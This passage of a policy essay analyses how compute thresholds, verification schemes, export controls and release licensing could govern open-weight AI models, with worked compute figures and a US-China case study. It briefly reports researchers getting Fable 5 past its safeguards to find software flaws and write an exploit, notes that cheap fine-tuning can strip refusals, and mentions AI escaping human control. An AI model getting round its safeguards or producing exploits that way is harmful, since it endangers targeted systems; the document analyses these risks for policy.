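The EU's method of counting leaves most of this out. The Commission asks developers to count the operations used to generate non-public training text, but not the compute used to train the model that wrote it. Suppose a teacher model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has 10¹¹ active weights and writes 100 billion tokens of answers for a student model to train on. At two operations per weight per token, that takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, one five-thousandth of the compute used to train the teacher. The student's developer adds only this amount to its total and may stay far below the threshold. Counting all of the teacher's training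 compute would cause a different problem, because a small, weak model that a company distilled from its own flagship would then cross the threshold too.

In 2026 distillation became a source of dispute between the United States and China. American companies warned the authorities in September about sophisticated attempts to use distillation to extract their models' capabilities, and China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). In November a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

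The accusers have an interest in this account, since the companies compete with the Chinese developers and the House report recommends building an American alternative to Chinese open models. Copying is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on one general index than every closed American model except Claude Opus 5.5, and a model does not usually overtake nearly all the models it could have copied by imitation alone. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that a crackdown on distillation, American chip controls and problems with Chinese chips could together leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, which is still less than a year.

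A crackdown would also be hard to complete. Martindale thinks companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that it is much harder to stop developers from buying other people's conversations with a model. The House report likewise finds that American firms are helping supply the data that trains Chinese models. Once a strong open-weight model exists, anyone can distil from a private copy, where no company can see or block the requests.

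### Fine-tuning and heavy use

Someone who starts from published weights needs very little compute. In the EU, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission chose this threshold because it expected that much extra training to change the model significantly, and it acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet it.

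For the invented model above, a third of the original compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the whole model on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 67,000 times less. Sixteen H100s at half speed could do it in about two hours. Many narrow changes need far fewer tokens, including teaching a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Commission's test is based on the assumption that a large change in risk takes a large amount of compute, which does not hold for removing safeguards.

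Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty separately caps fine-tuning at 10²³ FLOP. That would stop a developer from adding a lot of new ability to an existing model, which improves on the EU's rule. It would not stop anyone from removing safeguards, since the job in this example uses less than a thousandth of that limit.

Users can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more compute when they run it. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, does better on hard tasks if it can write more. A program can run the same model many times and keep the best result. According to *Beyond Training*, every existing threshold applies to training, and none imposes a duty based on compute at the time of use.

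Running a cyberattack with a model can take little compute compared with training one. An attack on AISI's simulated company network could use up to 100 million tokens. For a model with 10¹¹ active weights and two operations per weight per token, that is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a thousand attempts would use one five-hundredth of the EU's training threshold. Barnett points out that if truly dangerous results needed enormous compute at the time of use, only large data centres could produce them, and a regime could monitor those. Future systems may need that much compute, but the cyberattacks AISI tested took far less.

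Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes supplementing compute thresholds with limits on which requests people can send to a model, at what scale, and who may use strong models through cloud companies. These limits would close part of the gap for closed models and hosted open ones, but they would not restrict anyone running a downloaded model on their own chips.

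### How states could check a compute agreement

An international limit on training would need more than self-reporting, because each state would suspect the others of cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describe how two rival governments could check each other.

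Scher and Thiergart would start by tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make advanced AI chips and a developer can split a training run between sites. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. New chips could instead report their own location, by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. Each chip would sign its reports with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

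The inspectors would next rule out sites too small for a large training run and ask the rest to account for their chips' time. Each data centre would keep a register of the jobs it ran, and the inspectors would check the register by rerunning a sample of jobs in a facility that both states trust. A site would pass if its unexplained chip time was too short for a forbidden run.

A strict compute limit needs much more intrusive inspection than a loose one, because even a small gap in the accounting can leave room for a prohibited run. At half speed, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If inspectors confirm 90% of that, the remaining 1.3 × 10²⁴ is well below a limit of 10²⁵ but already above Scher and colleagues' proposed ban at 10²⁴. After eight months, the unexplained computation would be enough for a run of 10²⁵.

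Physical limits could make cheating harder. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The sets could still answer users' requests but not easily join a large training run.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat safely:

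- security features inside the chips, which record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that compare a site's power use with the jobs it declares
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- each state's own intelligence services

Only the last three are close to ready. The others need years of research and testing before they could withstand a determined government's efforts to get round them. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar view but think that access can often replace technology, so states that let inspectors into their data centres could begin verifying many kinds of agreement very soon. The main obstacle would then be political.

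Relatively few states would have to agree at first. Barnett thinks the United States and China, the main developers of AI, could build an agreement and bring in their allies. He expects this to become harder as more countries acquire chips. Developers may also learn to train across many small sites, and Rahman's simulations suggest they could already exceed the EU's threshold that way.

### What inspectors would miss

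Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months. This limit keeps the scheme from intruding on ordinary research but also leaves it with no control over open-weight models. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Fine-tuning can take nearly as few. Even inspectors who knew the location of every large data centre would not notice a group removing a model's safeguards on a rented server.

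Even much tighter rules would leave this gap. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the strictest limit in the literature according to Rahman. Kimi K3, stored at half a byte per weight, fits in the memory of ten H200s, which have more memory than H100s but about the same speed. So a criminal group could run one of the strongest open models of 2026 without having to register its chips. Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed. That would help with the largest models, but a model the size of Gemma 4 31B fits on one gaming graphics card, and no state is likely to register those.

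States also could not confirm that everyone had kept an agreement to delete a dangerous model, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, even for a model whose weights nobody has published.

Barnett concludes that states would have to prevent dangerous models from being trained. His plan combines a ban above a compute threshold with limits on research that makes training more efficient, since otherwise the threshold would soon stop working. The plan is consistent but demanding, because governments would have to track researchers and interview them about their work. Barnett also accepts that the limits would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

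Whether published models have already defeated such a plan depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. Barnett mainly worries about global catastrophe, including from AI systems that escape human control, and he does not think existing models are dangerous enough to cause one. If he is right, a compute limit could still prevent the models he fears, provided states agreed on it before anyone trained one. A limit on future training comes too late to prevent cyberattacks on poorly defended companies, because people have already downloaded models that can carry out such attacks.

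The European rules are weaker than a ban, but they are already in force. They bind any developer who wants to sell in the EU and do not require another state's consent. A developer planning a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission while the model's weights are still private, which gives the Commission time to ask questions and demand tests. The Commission can also recall a model from the market, but a recall would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

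## Can export controls keep chips and weights from spreading?

Export controls mainly restrict what leaves a country, unlike the EU's rules, which cover models entering its market. Export controls can slow the spread of chips, and of weights that a developer keeps private. They do very little about open weights, partly because American law exempts published material and partly because nobody can find all the copies.

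### How an export control works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls that matter for AI. It publishes a list of items, each with a classification number and a technical description, which for chips is mostly about speed. An exporter looks up the item's number and the destination to see whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, the exporter can find out from a published policy whether the bureau will lean towards approval or denial.

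The controls also cover some transactions that don't look like exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the law may treat this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. Under the foreign direct product rule, controls can apply to goods that a foreign company makes abroad with American technology. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for supplying the Chinese company Huawei with about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and software over four years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The United States was able to punish a foreign company under the rule, but only after the goods had arrived.

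The regulations do not cover "published" technology or software, which the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting it on a public website counts as publishing, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

A developer doesn't need an export licence to post weights that foreigners will download, because posting the weights publishes them and the controls don't cover published technology. According to an older official explanation in the Code of Federal Regulations, the controls did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question", as when a researcher sends a paper to a publisher abroad. Model licences that forbid certain uses, as Meta's does, probably make no difference, since the test is whether people may pass the file on.

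The government could narrow the exclusion, as it has done before. Files that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun's frame remain controlled even after someone posts them online. Weights are similar because anyone with the right equipment can load and use them. A comparable exception for dangerous models would give the bureau power over American developers before release, but it would not retrieve copies already released.

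Restricting open releases would also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025) think that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably does not cover weights. But they conclude that such a restriction would be a prior restraint, a government barrier to expression before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

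### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The United States first tried to control weights directly in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a classification number for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to almost any country, and the bureau would have refused by default unless the destination was one of the United States' 18 closest partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. The bureau argued that a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's abilities permanently, and that further copying would be hard to stop after a single leak.

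Both reasons apply even more strongly to publication, yet the rule exempted open-weight models. The bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also decided that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", because small research groups and companies could study and adapt open models. Oddly, a developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to one hospital in Brazil, and the bureau would probably have refused it, but the developer could have published the same weights for anyone, including terrorists, without a licence.

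The bureau also exempted any closed model weaker than the strongest open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. If open models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones, as AISI found for cyberattacks, each closed model would have stayed under control for roughly that long. The bureau accepted this because it expected increasingly powerful models to become available from foreign sources and thought it pointless to control anything behind the frontier. It aimed for "staged" diffusion, which would give governments and developers time to understand each generation of models and prepare safety measures before the weights spread.

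The rule also limited chip exports. Countries that were neither close partners nor under the strictest controls would each have had a default quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has 989 × 16, or about 15,800 units, so the quota equaled about 50,000 H100s.

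Running at half speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 47 days and match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in a day and a half. The bureau intended these countries to be able to develop anything short of the frontier. The quota would have kept them from leading but still let them publish strong models a few months behind the leaders.

The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Snyder (2025). It promised a replacement. With the rescission, the government lost the rule's classification number for weights, so it had no ready-made control on models when it wanted one a year later.

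### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code that exploited a flaw.

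On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

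The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The legal basis was uncertain, because it isn't clear that anything is exported when a person in Canada uses a model hosted in the United States. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, which the bureau has usually taken to mean revealing something like source code. Users of a hosted model never see its weights or code. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

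The government's best reply is that access gives away the technology indirectly, because rivals can distil the model. The essay argues that this is weak because the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the compiled code of ordinary software as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. Compiled code is the form that computers run and people can barely read.

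A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The firm warned that if the bureau can regulate remote access, its authority could extend to a wide range of companies that sell AI through the cloud. Without that power, export controls can clearly cover a transfer of private weights but may not cover the sale of access to a closed model, which is how most foreigners use one. The controls also exempt publication.

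The order was indiscriminate, since a rule about foreigners shut out Americans too. It is doubtful that it made anyone safer. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld only what an attacker could get elsewhere. Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the government reversed course because such a restriction is hard to sustain when similar abilities are available elsewhere. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had added safeguards, so it may have got what it wanted. In that case the order worked as leverage, because Anthropic, unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, could change the model for every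 user at once.

### What can still be controlled after release

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control when they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning scarce inputs or services that an activity depends on. The table lists the main candidates.

| Chokepoint | Who would have to enforce it | Effect on a file already copied |
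|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and the countries where factories make or resell chips | Limits who can run the largest models |
| Chipmaking tools | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan | None at first; later, fewer chips to run it on |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Any country with large data centres, above all the United States | Hosts can refuse to run it; private machines still can |
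| Model repositories | The United States, for Hugging Face and GitHub | Harder to find, but existing copies remain |
| Procurement bans | Each government, for its own agencies and suppliers | None outside those organisations |
| Sanctions on the developer | The United States, and any allies that join | None; may slow the developer's next model |

Chips have the best-established export controls. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, extended the controls to more countries a year later, and added high-bandwidth memory, which large models need to run quickly, in December 2024. Smugglers can move chips, but chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Chip controls are much less useful against a criminal group with a downloaded model, because the group needs only a few chips and can rent them.

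Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to work than controls on chips but are harder to evade. The most important of these machines are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Chiu (2026) reports in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China's newest lithography machines are not yet ready for production, and that American and allied companies are speeding China's progress by continuing to service equipment there. Ending this servicing would constrain China because the machines need constant maintenance. Model weights need no maintenance, so no similar control exists for them.

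Hosting companies have more influence than export controls over models that people have already downloaded, because they can monitor customers and refuse service. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so American hosting rules would cover much of the supply. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that don't achieve their aims but suggests policymakers look to the firms that provide access to models.

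The government has already moved in this direction. When the bureau dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, it also issued guidance on the penalties for letting others use American chips to train or run Chinese AI models. American hosts were still offering Chinese models in 2026, so the guidance was evidently not a general ban. A stricter rule would be easy to apply to a company that advertises Kimi K3 by name, but much harder to apply to one that rents out bare chips.

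Requiring repositories to check users before they download anything would cover more people. An article in Just Security objects that this would defeat the purpose of open access, and that export controls do little about misuse at home. The first objection is strong for ordinary models, but for a model with a dangerous ability, ending open access would be the aim of the rule. An American rule would not, however, reach repositories in China, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

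Banning Chinese models is a different problem, because those models come into the United States rather than leave it. According to Tech Policy Press, some American officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in the summer of 2026, in retaliation for alleged distillation. An existing executive order on foreign threats to communications technology may fit better than export law because it was designed for imports. Sanctions law allows the president to block many dealings with foreigners, but an exception for "informational materials" might protect published weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would instead require safety testing of every model, whatever its country of origin.

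A ban on using Chinese models in government or business could be worthwhile for reasons such as protecting data or avoiding dependence on a rival. But it would do little about misuse, because the people who obeyed it would not be the ones planning attacks.

The United States can also target developers through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them. The Commerce Department added Z.AI, under its earlier name Zhipu, in January 2025. Nineteen months later the company released GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. The listing may have slowed Z.AI, but it did not stop it from training a strong model, and the list has no effect on what a company publishes.

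### Two earlier attempts

The United States has tried before to keep technology from a rival with its allies' help. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, ran from 1949 to 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris to agree on lists of technology, including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. COCOM was not based on a treaty, so each government enforced the lists itself.

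*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what COCOM can teach about the controls on China, gives COCOM modest credit. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated that controls on electronics had helped give the United States a lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The Soviet Union smuggled goods, spied, and bought through third countries. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had become much quieter. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union the advanced milling machines that made the submarines' propellers.

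The study attributes much of the West's lead to the Soviet economy's failure to make wide use of the Western technology it obtained, of which there was a good deal. That failure made the controls look more effective than they were. Chinese companies, by contrast, are putting the technology they acquire to wide use and improving on it. The study also finds that COCOM's lists kept growing, which made them harder to enforce and caused quarrels among the allies.

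No body today has COCOM's role. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and lets each decide what to export. SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Sweden, notes that it is open to interpretation whether multilateral export-control standards cover AI models at all. A COCOM for chips is still imaginable, because the equipment needed to make them comes from a few friendly countries. But COCOM is a poor guide to controlling weights, because one leaked copy of a model would supply everyone, whereas the Soviet Union had to buy more machines to make more propellers.

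The American campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s is a closer parallel, since encryption software is also a file that anyone can copy. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. From 1996, the amended Code of Federal Regulations kept encryption software under export control even after publication, and an exception for weights would do the same.

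The controls on encryption did not last. Foreign companies could write equivalent software, so the rules mainly hurt American sellers. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring licenses to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in early 2000. Today the regulations generally do not cover publicly available encryption software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*.

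The parallel with encryption is incomplete. A good programmer anywhere could build strong encryption from published mathematics, but nobody can rebuild a leading model's weights that way because training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Controls on private weights should therefore work better than the encryption controls did. Once a developer has published the weights, though, a ban on sharing them would be about as hard to enforce as the ban on sharing PGP.

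### Buying time or speeding up substitutes

In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that export controls are useful even if the delay they cause is temporary. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that controls shorten the delay by forcing rivals to build substitutes. After three years of chip restrictions, they write, the gap with China had narrowed, and Chinese open-weight models had risen from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models. They also note that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic, and that within days the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

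Some of this evidence is weak. Z.AI must have begun training GLM-5.2 long before the order, so the order can only have affected the timing and advertising of the release. OpenRouter's figures reflect the models' price as well as their ability. The gap might also have narrowed further without chip controls, but nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to the best chips.

Beijing's own behaviour is better evidence. When the United States allowed limited sales of H200s, the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying them, to create demand for Chinese chips. This fits the argument about substitutes, since China was willing to accept worse hardware in return for independence. But Graylin and Rosenwasser acknowledge that the H200 outperformed the Chinese chips available. The controls were therefore still putting China at a disadvantage after more than three years,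 although they were also encouraging the industry that may eventually remove that disadvantage.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also suggest that controls pushed China to give its models away. This is plausible, because a company without enough chips to serve many customers loses less by letting others run its model. But Meta, Mistral and Amazon publish weights without facing such restrictions, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese commercial strategy of giving away the weights and selling products and services around them. So lifting the chip controls would probably not end open releases from China.

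How long a control delays its targets depends mainly on how quickly they can find a substitute. A chip industry takes years to build, so controls on chips and chipmaking tools can cause the longest delays, but several countries must keep them in place throughout. Customers of a hosted model can switch to another in days, so cutting off their access helps only if no open model can do the same thing. Anthropic's tests suggest that open models could already do what prompted the June order. Cutting off access to Mythos Preview could have helped, because open models took about seven months to match its cyber skills.

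Restricting American open-weight models would barely slow the spread of capable models, since Chinese open-weight models are stronger. Just Security points out that it would also push most governments, universities and start-ups toward Chinese models, because they cannot train frontier models themselves.

Chip controls can delay a Chinese developer's next model, but they give the United States no say in what happens to the model once it is trained. A company that needs six extra months to train a model can still upload it in an afternoon. Whether it is allowed to do so is mainly up to the Chinese government, which has drafted its own controls.

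## Can licensing of releases work if some states do not take part?

Under licensing, a developer needs its government's permission to release a model, so Beijing could refuse a Chinese release before the weights are public. But each government can refuse only the developers under its own authority, and people everywhere can download weights published in any other country. Licensing by some states can therefore delay the spread of a capability but cannot prevent it. The length of the delay depends mainly on China, whose companies publish the strongest open models.

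### Before training, release or export

Before training, officials have no model to test, but they can judge the developer's plans, such as the size of the run and the security of the data centre, and approve the run on condition that the weights stay private. That condition would settle the question of publication months before the model is finished. But the government needs a way to decide who must apply, in practice a compute threshold, and a developer that reaches the same capability with a run below the threshold does not have to apply.

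Requiring a licence before release lets officials test the finished model. If they wrongly refuse an open release, they can approve it a month later, but they cannot get the weights back after wrongly approving one. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raises the concern that officials have no reliable way to measure dangerous capabilities and so will sometimes misjudge them.

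Developers often sell access to a model before they publish its weights, and officials could use that gap. Moonshot AI waited 11 days with Kimi K3 and 12 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.AI waited two weeks with GLM-5.3, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 during its gap, but they had no power to stop Moonshot AI from publishing the weights. A licensing requirement would let the developer's own government delay publication until it was satisfied.

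Export licensing works for private weights that a developer hands to a foreign customer, but it works poorly for published weights because an upload reaches domestic and foreign users at once. A government must either treat the upload as an export, which in effect requires a licence before release, or exempt it from export controls, as American law does.

### One release serves the whole world

A limit on publishing model weights can fail even if most states take part, because one published copy can supply everyone. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, since the least careful participant determines the result for all. Many other international agreements achieve something in proportion to their membership. If half the world's polluters cut their emissions, for example, the air gets cleaner even if the rest do nothing.

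A holdout is a state that could produce strong open-weight models but does not join or enforce an agreement. A hypothetical example shows how much one holdout matters. Suppose ten states each have one developer that could publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each developer has a 10% chance of doing so in any month, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them publishes in a given month is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the ability has about a 65% chance of becoming public each month, and the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5 months. If nine of the states require a license for release and never grant one, only the holdout's 10% chance remains, and the average wait is ten months.

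| States that do not refuse | Chance of a release each month | Average wait | Chance of a release within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 months | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 months | 99.8% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 months | 92% |
| 1 | 10% | 10 months | 72% |
| 0 | 0% | No release | 0% |

The first five states to join add less than a month to the average wait. The ninth adds almost five months, and the agreement can only delay a release, not prevent it, until the tenth joins. An agreement could look successful because it has many members and still have almost no effect.

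Even so, if nine of the ten states took part, the average wait would be more than six times longer, which could be very useful to people who have software to repair. The wait could also vary widely. With one holdout, there is a 10% chance of a release in the first month and a 28% chance of none for a whole year, so nobody could plan around the ten-month average.

### How far to trust the example

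Real developers are not equally likely to release a model. Suppose one has a 40% chance of doing so each month and the other nine have 2% each. The average wait for a release is then two months. If the nine weaker developers all refrain, the wait rises only to two and a half months, but if the strong one refrains and the nine carry on, it rises to six. In this case, an agreement with the strong developer alone would delay a release longer than an agreement with the other nine.

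Producers also influence one another. If all ten are waiting for the same new training method, they may all become able to publish in the same month. In the extreme case, they always become able to publish together. If the chance of this happening is 10% each month, the average wait is ten months whether nine states join or none do. The simple example therefore overstates how much partial restraint delays publication when producers tend to succeed together.

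When others stop publishing, a holdout could attract users who have nowhere else to get an open model, which might lead it to publish sooner. If its monthly chance of a release doubled from 10% to 20%, the average wait would fall from ten months to five. But developers learn from each other's published models, so a holdout might progress more slowly without them. If its chance halved to 5%, the average wait would be 20 months. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

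The least realistic assumption is that the chance stays the same from month to month. Training keeps getting cheaper, so a holdout that can't manage it in January may find it easy by December. If the lone holdout's chance starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points each month, the average wait falls from ten months to about four and a half.

The number of possible holdouts is uncertain too. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and 4 do both. The best open models still come from China and the United States, so few of these projects could be serious holdouts today. More than half of the 40 also depend on other developers' weights. If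 the leading producers stopped publishing, these projects could keep the models they have already downloaded but would have to do without new ones.

China, on the other hand, matches the strong producer in the second example. Its companies compete fiercely, and two of them, Z.AI and Moonshot AI, made the strongest open releases between June and November 2026. But one government can bind them all, so they count as one potential holdout from an agreement.

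### Why China publishes its best models

Beijing and the companies each have reasons to publish model weights. Cheung and Wang (2026) set out most of them in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

One reason Chinese companies publish weights is a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's compute and is two years behind as a result. Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share of the world's compute imply about 14%. In 2025 America's four biggest technology firms put at least $350 billion into AI, and comparable Chinese firms put in less than $40 billion between them. By publishing weights, Chinese companies get developers around the world to improve their models without using Chinese chips. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt,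 Nong and colleagues, traces the turn to open weights to 2022, when the American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT came a month apart.

Open weights also help China's chip industry. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Nvidia has a further advantage in CUDA, the software that most AI developers write their programs for. When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, Huawei and other chipmakers can adapt their hardware and software to it directly.

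Influence abroad is another reason. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to provide development finance before anyone else proposed an alternative. The new organisation mainly offers access to models, which China has already made available. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them.

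Lawfare likens this to China's earlier exports of telephone networks. Ethiopia accepted subsidised Chinese equipment, then needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain its bargaining position. Weights give Beijing a weaker hold than a telephone network does, because a ministry with its own copy of Qwen can keep using it whatever China decides. But Lawfare argues that the weights are useless without the surrounding technology, much of which China also sells.

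The last official reason is sovereignty. Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, told a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court in May that open weights are digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. The government, banks and armed forces want models that they can run offline on classified data and that no foreign supplier can switch off. The American order that took Fable 5 offline in June probably added to their concern about relying on foreign suppliers.

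Beijing wants Chinese institutions to hold the weights for reasons of sovereignty and to support domestic chips, but a developer could give the weights to Huawei and the army without posting them on Hugging Face. Only the hope of free improvements, influence abroad and the companies' commercial interests depend on letting anyone download them. Beijing could therefore withhold its most dangerous models and keep much of what it values in open weights.

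Chinese AI companies disagree about publishing their weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, told an interviewer that Americans "just don't accept your API" if the company is Chinese, so Z.AI has to publish its weights to reach them. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about revenue from paid access. Limits on publishing would hurt Z.AI more than ByteDance, which might welcome them.

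### What would change Beijing's mind

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the Chinese government can stop a release whenever it likes. Officials allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they cannot have considered the risk unacceptable. Webster does not expect fear of dissidents to change this, because internet users in China pass through several layers of identity checks and the models have some political discipline trained into their weights. Webster thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is much more likely to cause a crackdown.

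An engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the chips to run the largest ones and the United States, which has the chips, already has better models. This argument is weaker now. Criminals can rent the chips, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since roughly matched Mythos 5, the model that worried Washington in June. Attackers who download Kimi K3.1 Pro may choose Chinese targets.

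In a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged open source, and foreign commentators noticed. He also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government has embraced open models without deciding how to balance them against security.

Chinese officials were already discussing limits in private. Reuters reported on 7 July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS, the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Two weeks later, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026),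 the Financial Times reported a wider consultation that included training data and chip designs.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules for which models developers may publish. At the May roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic technology would only file paperwork, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology that involves national security would normally stay closed. Huang Li, in research funded by a state programme, calls for a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Özcan and colleagues, writing from outside China, also recommend tiered release.

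The tiers resemble what Western proponents of licensing want, but the scholars are only advising, and the government has not adopted a tiered law. In October it chose a different instrument.

### The draft export controls
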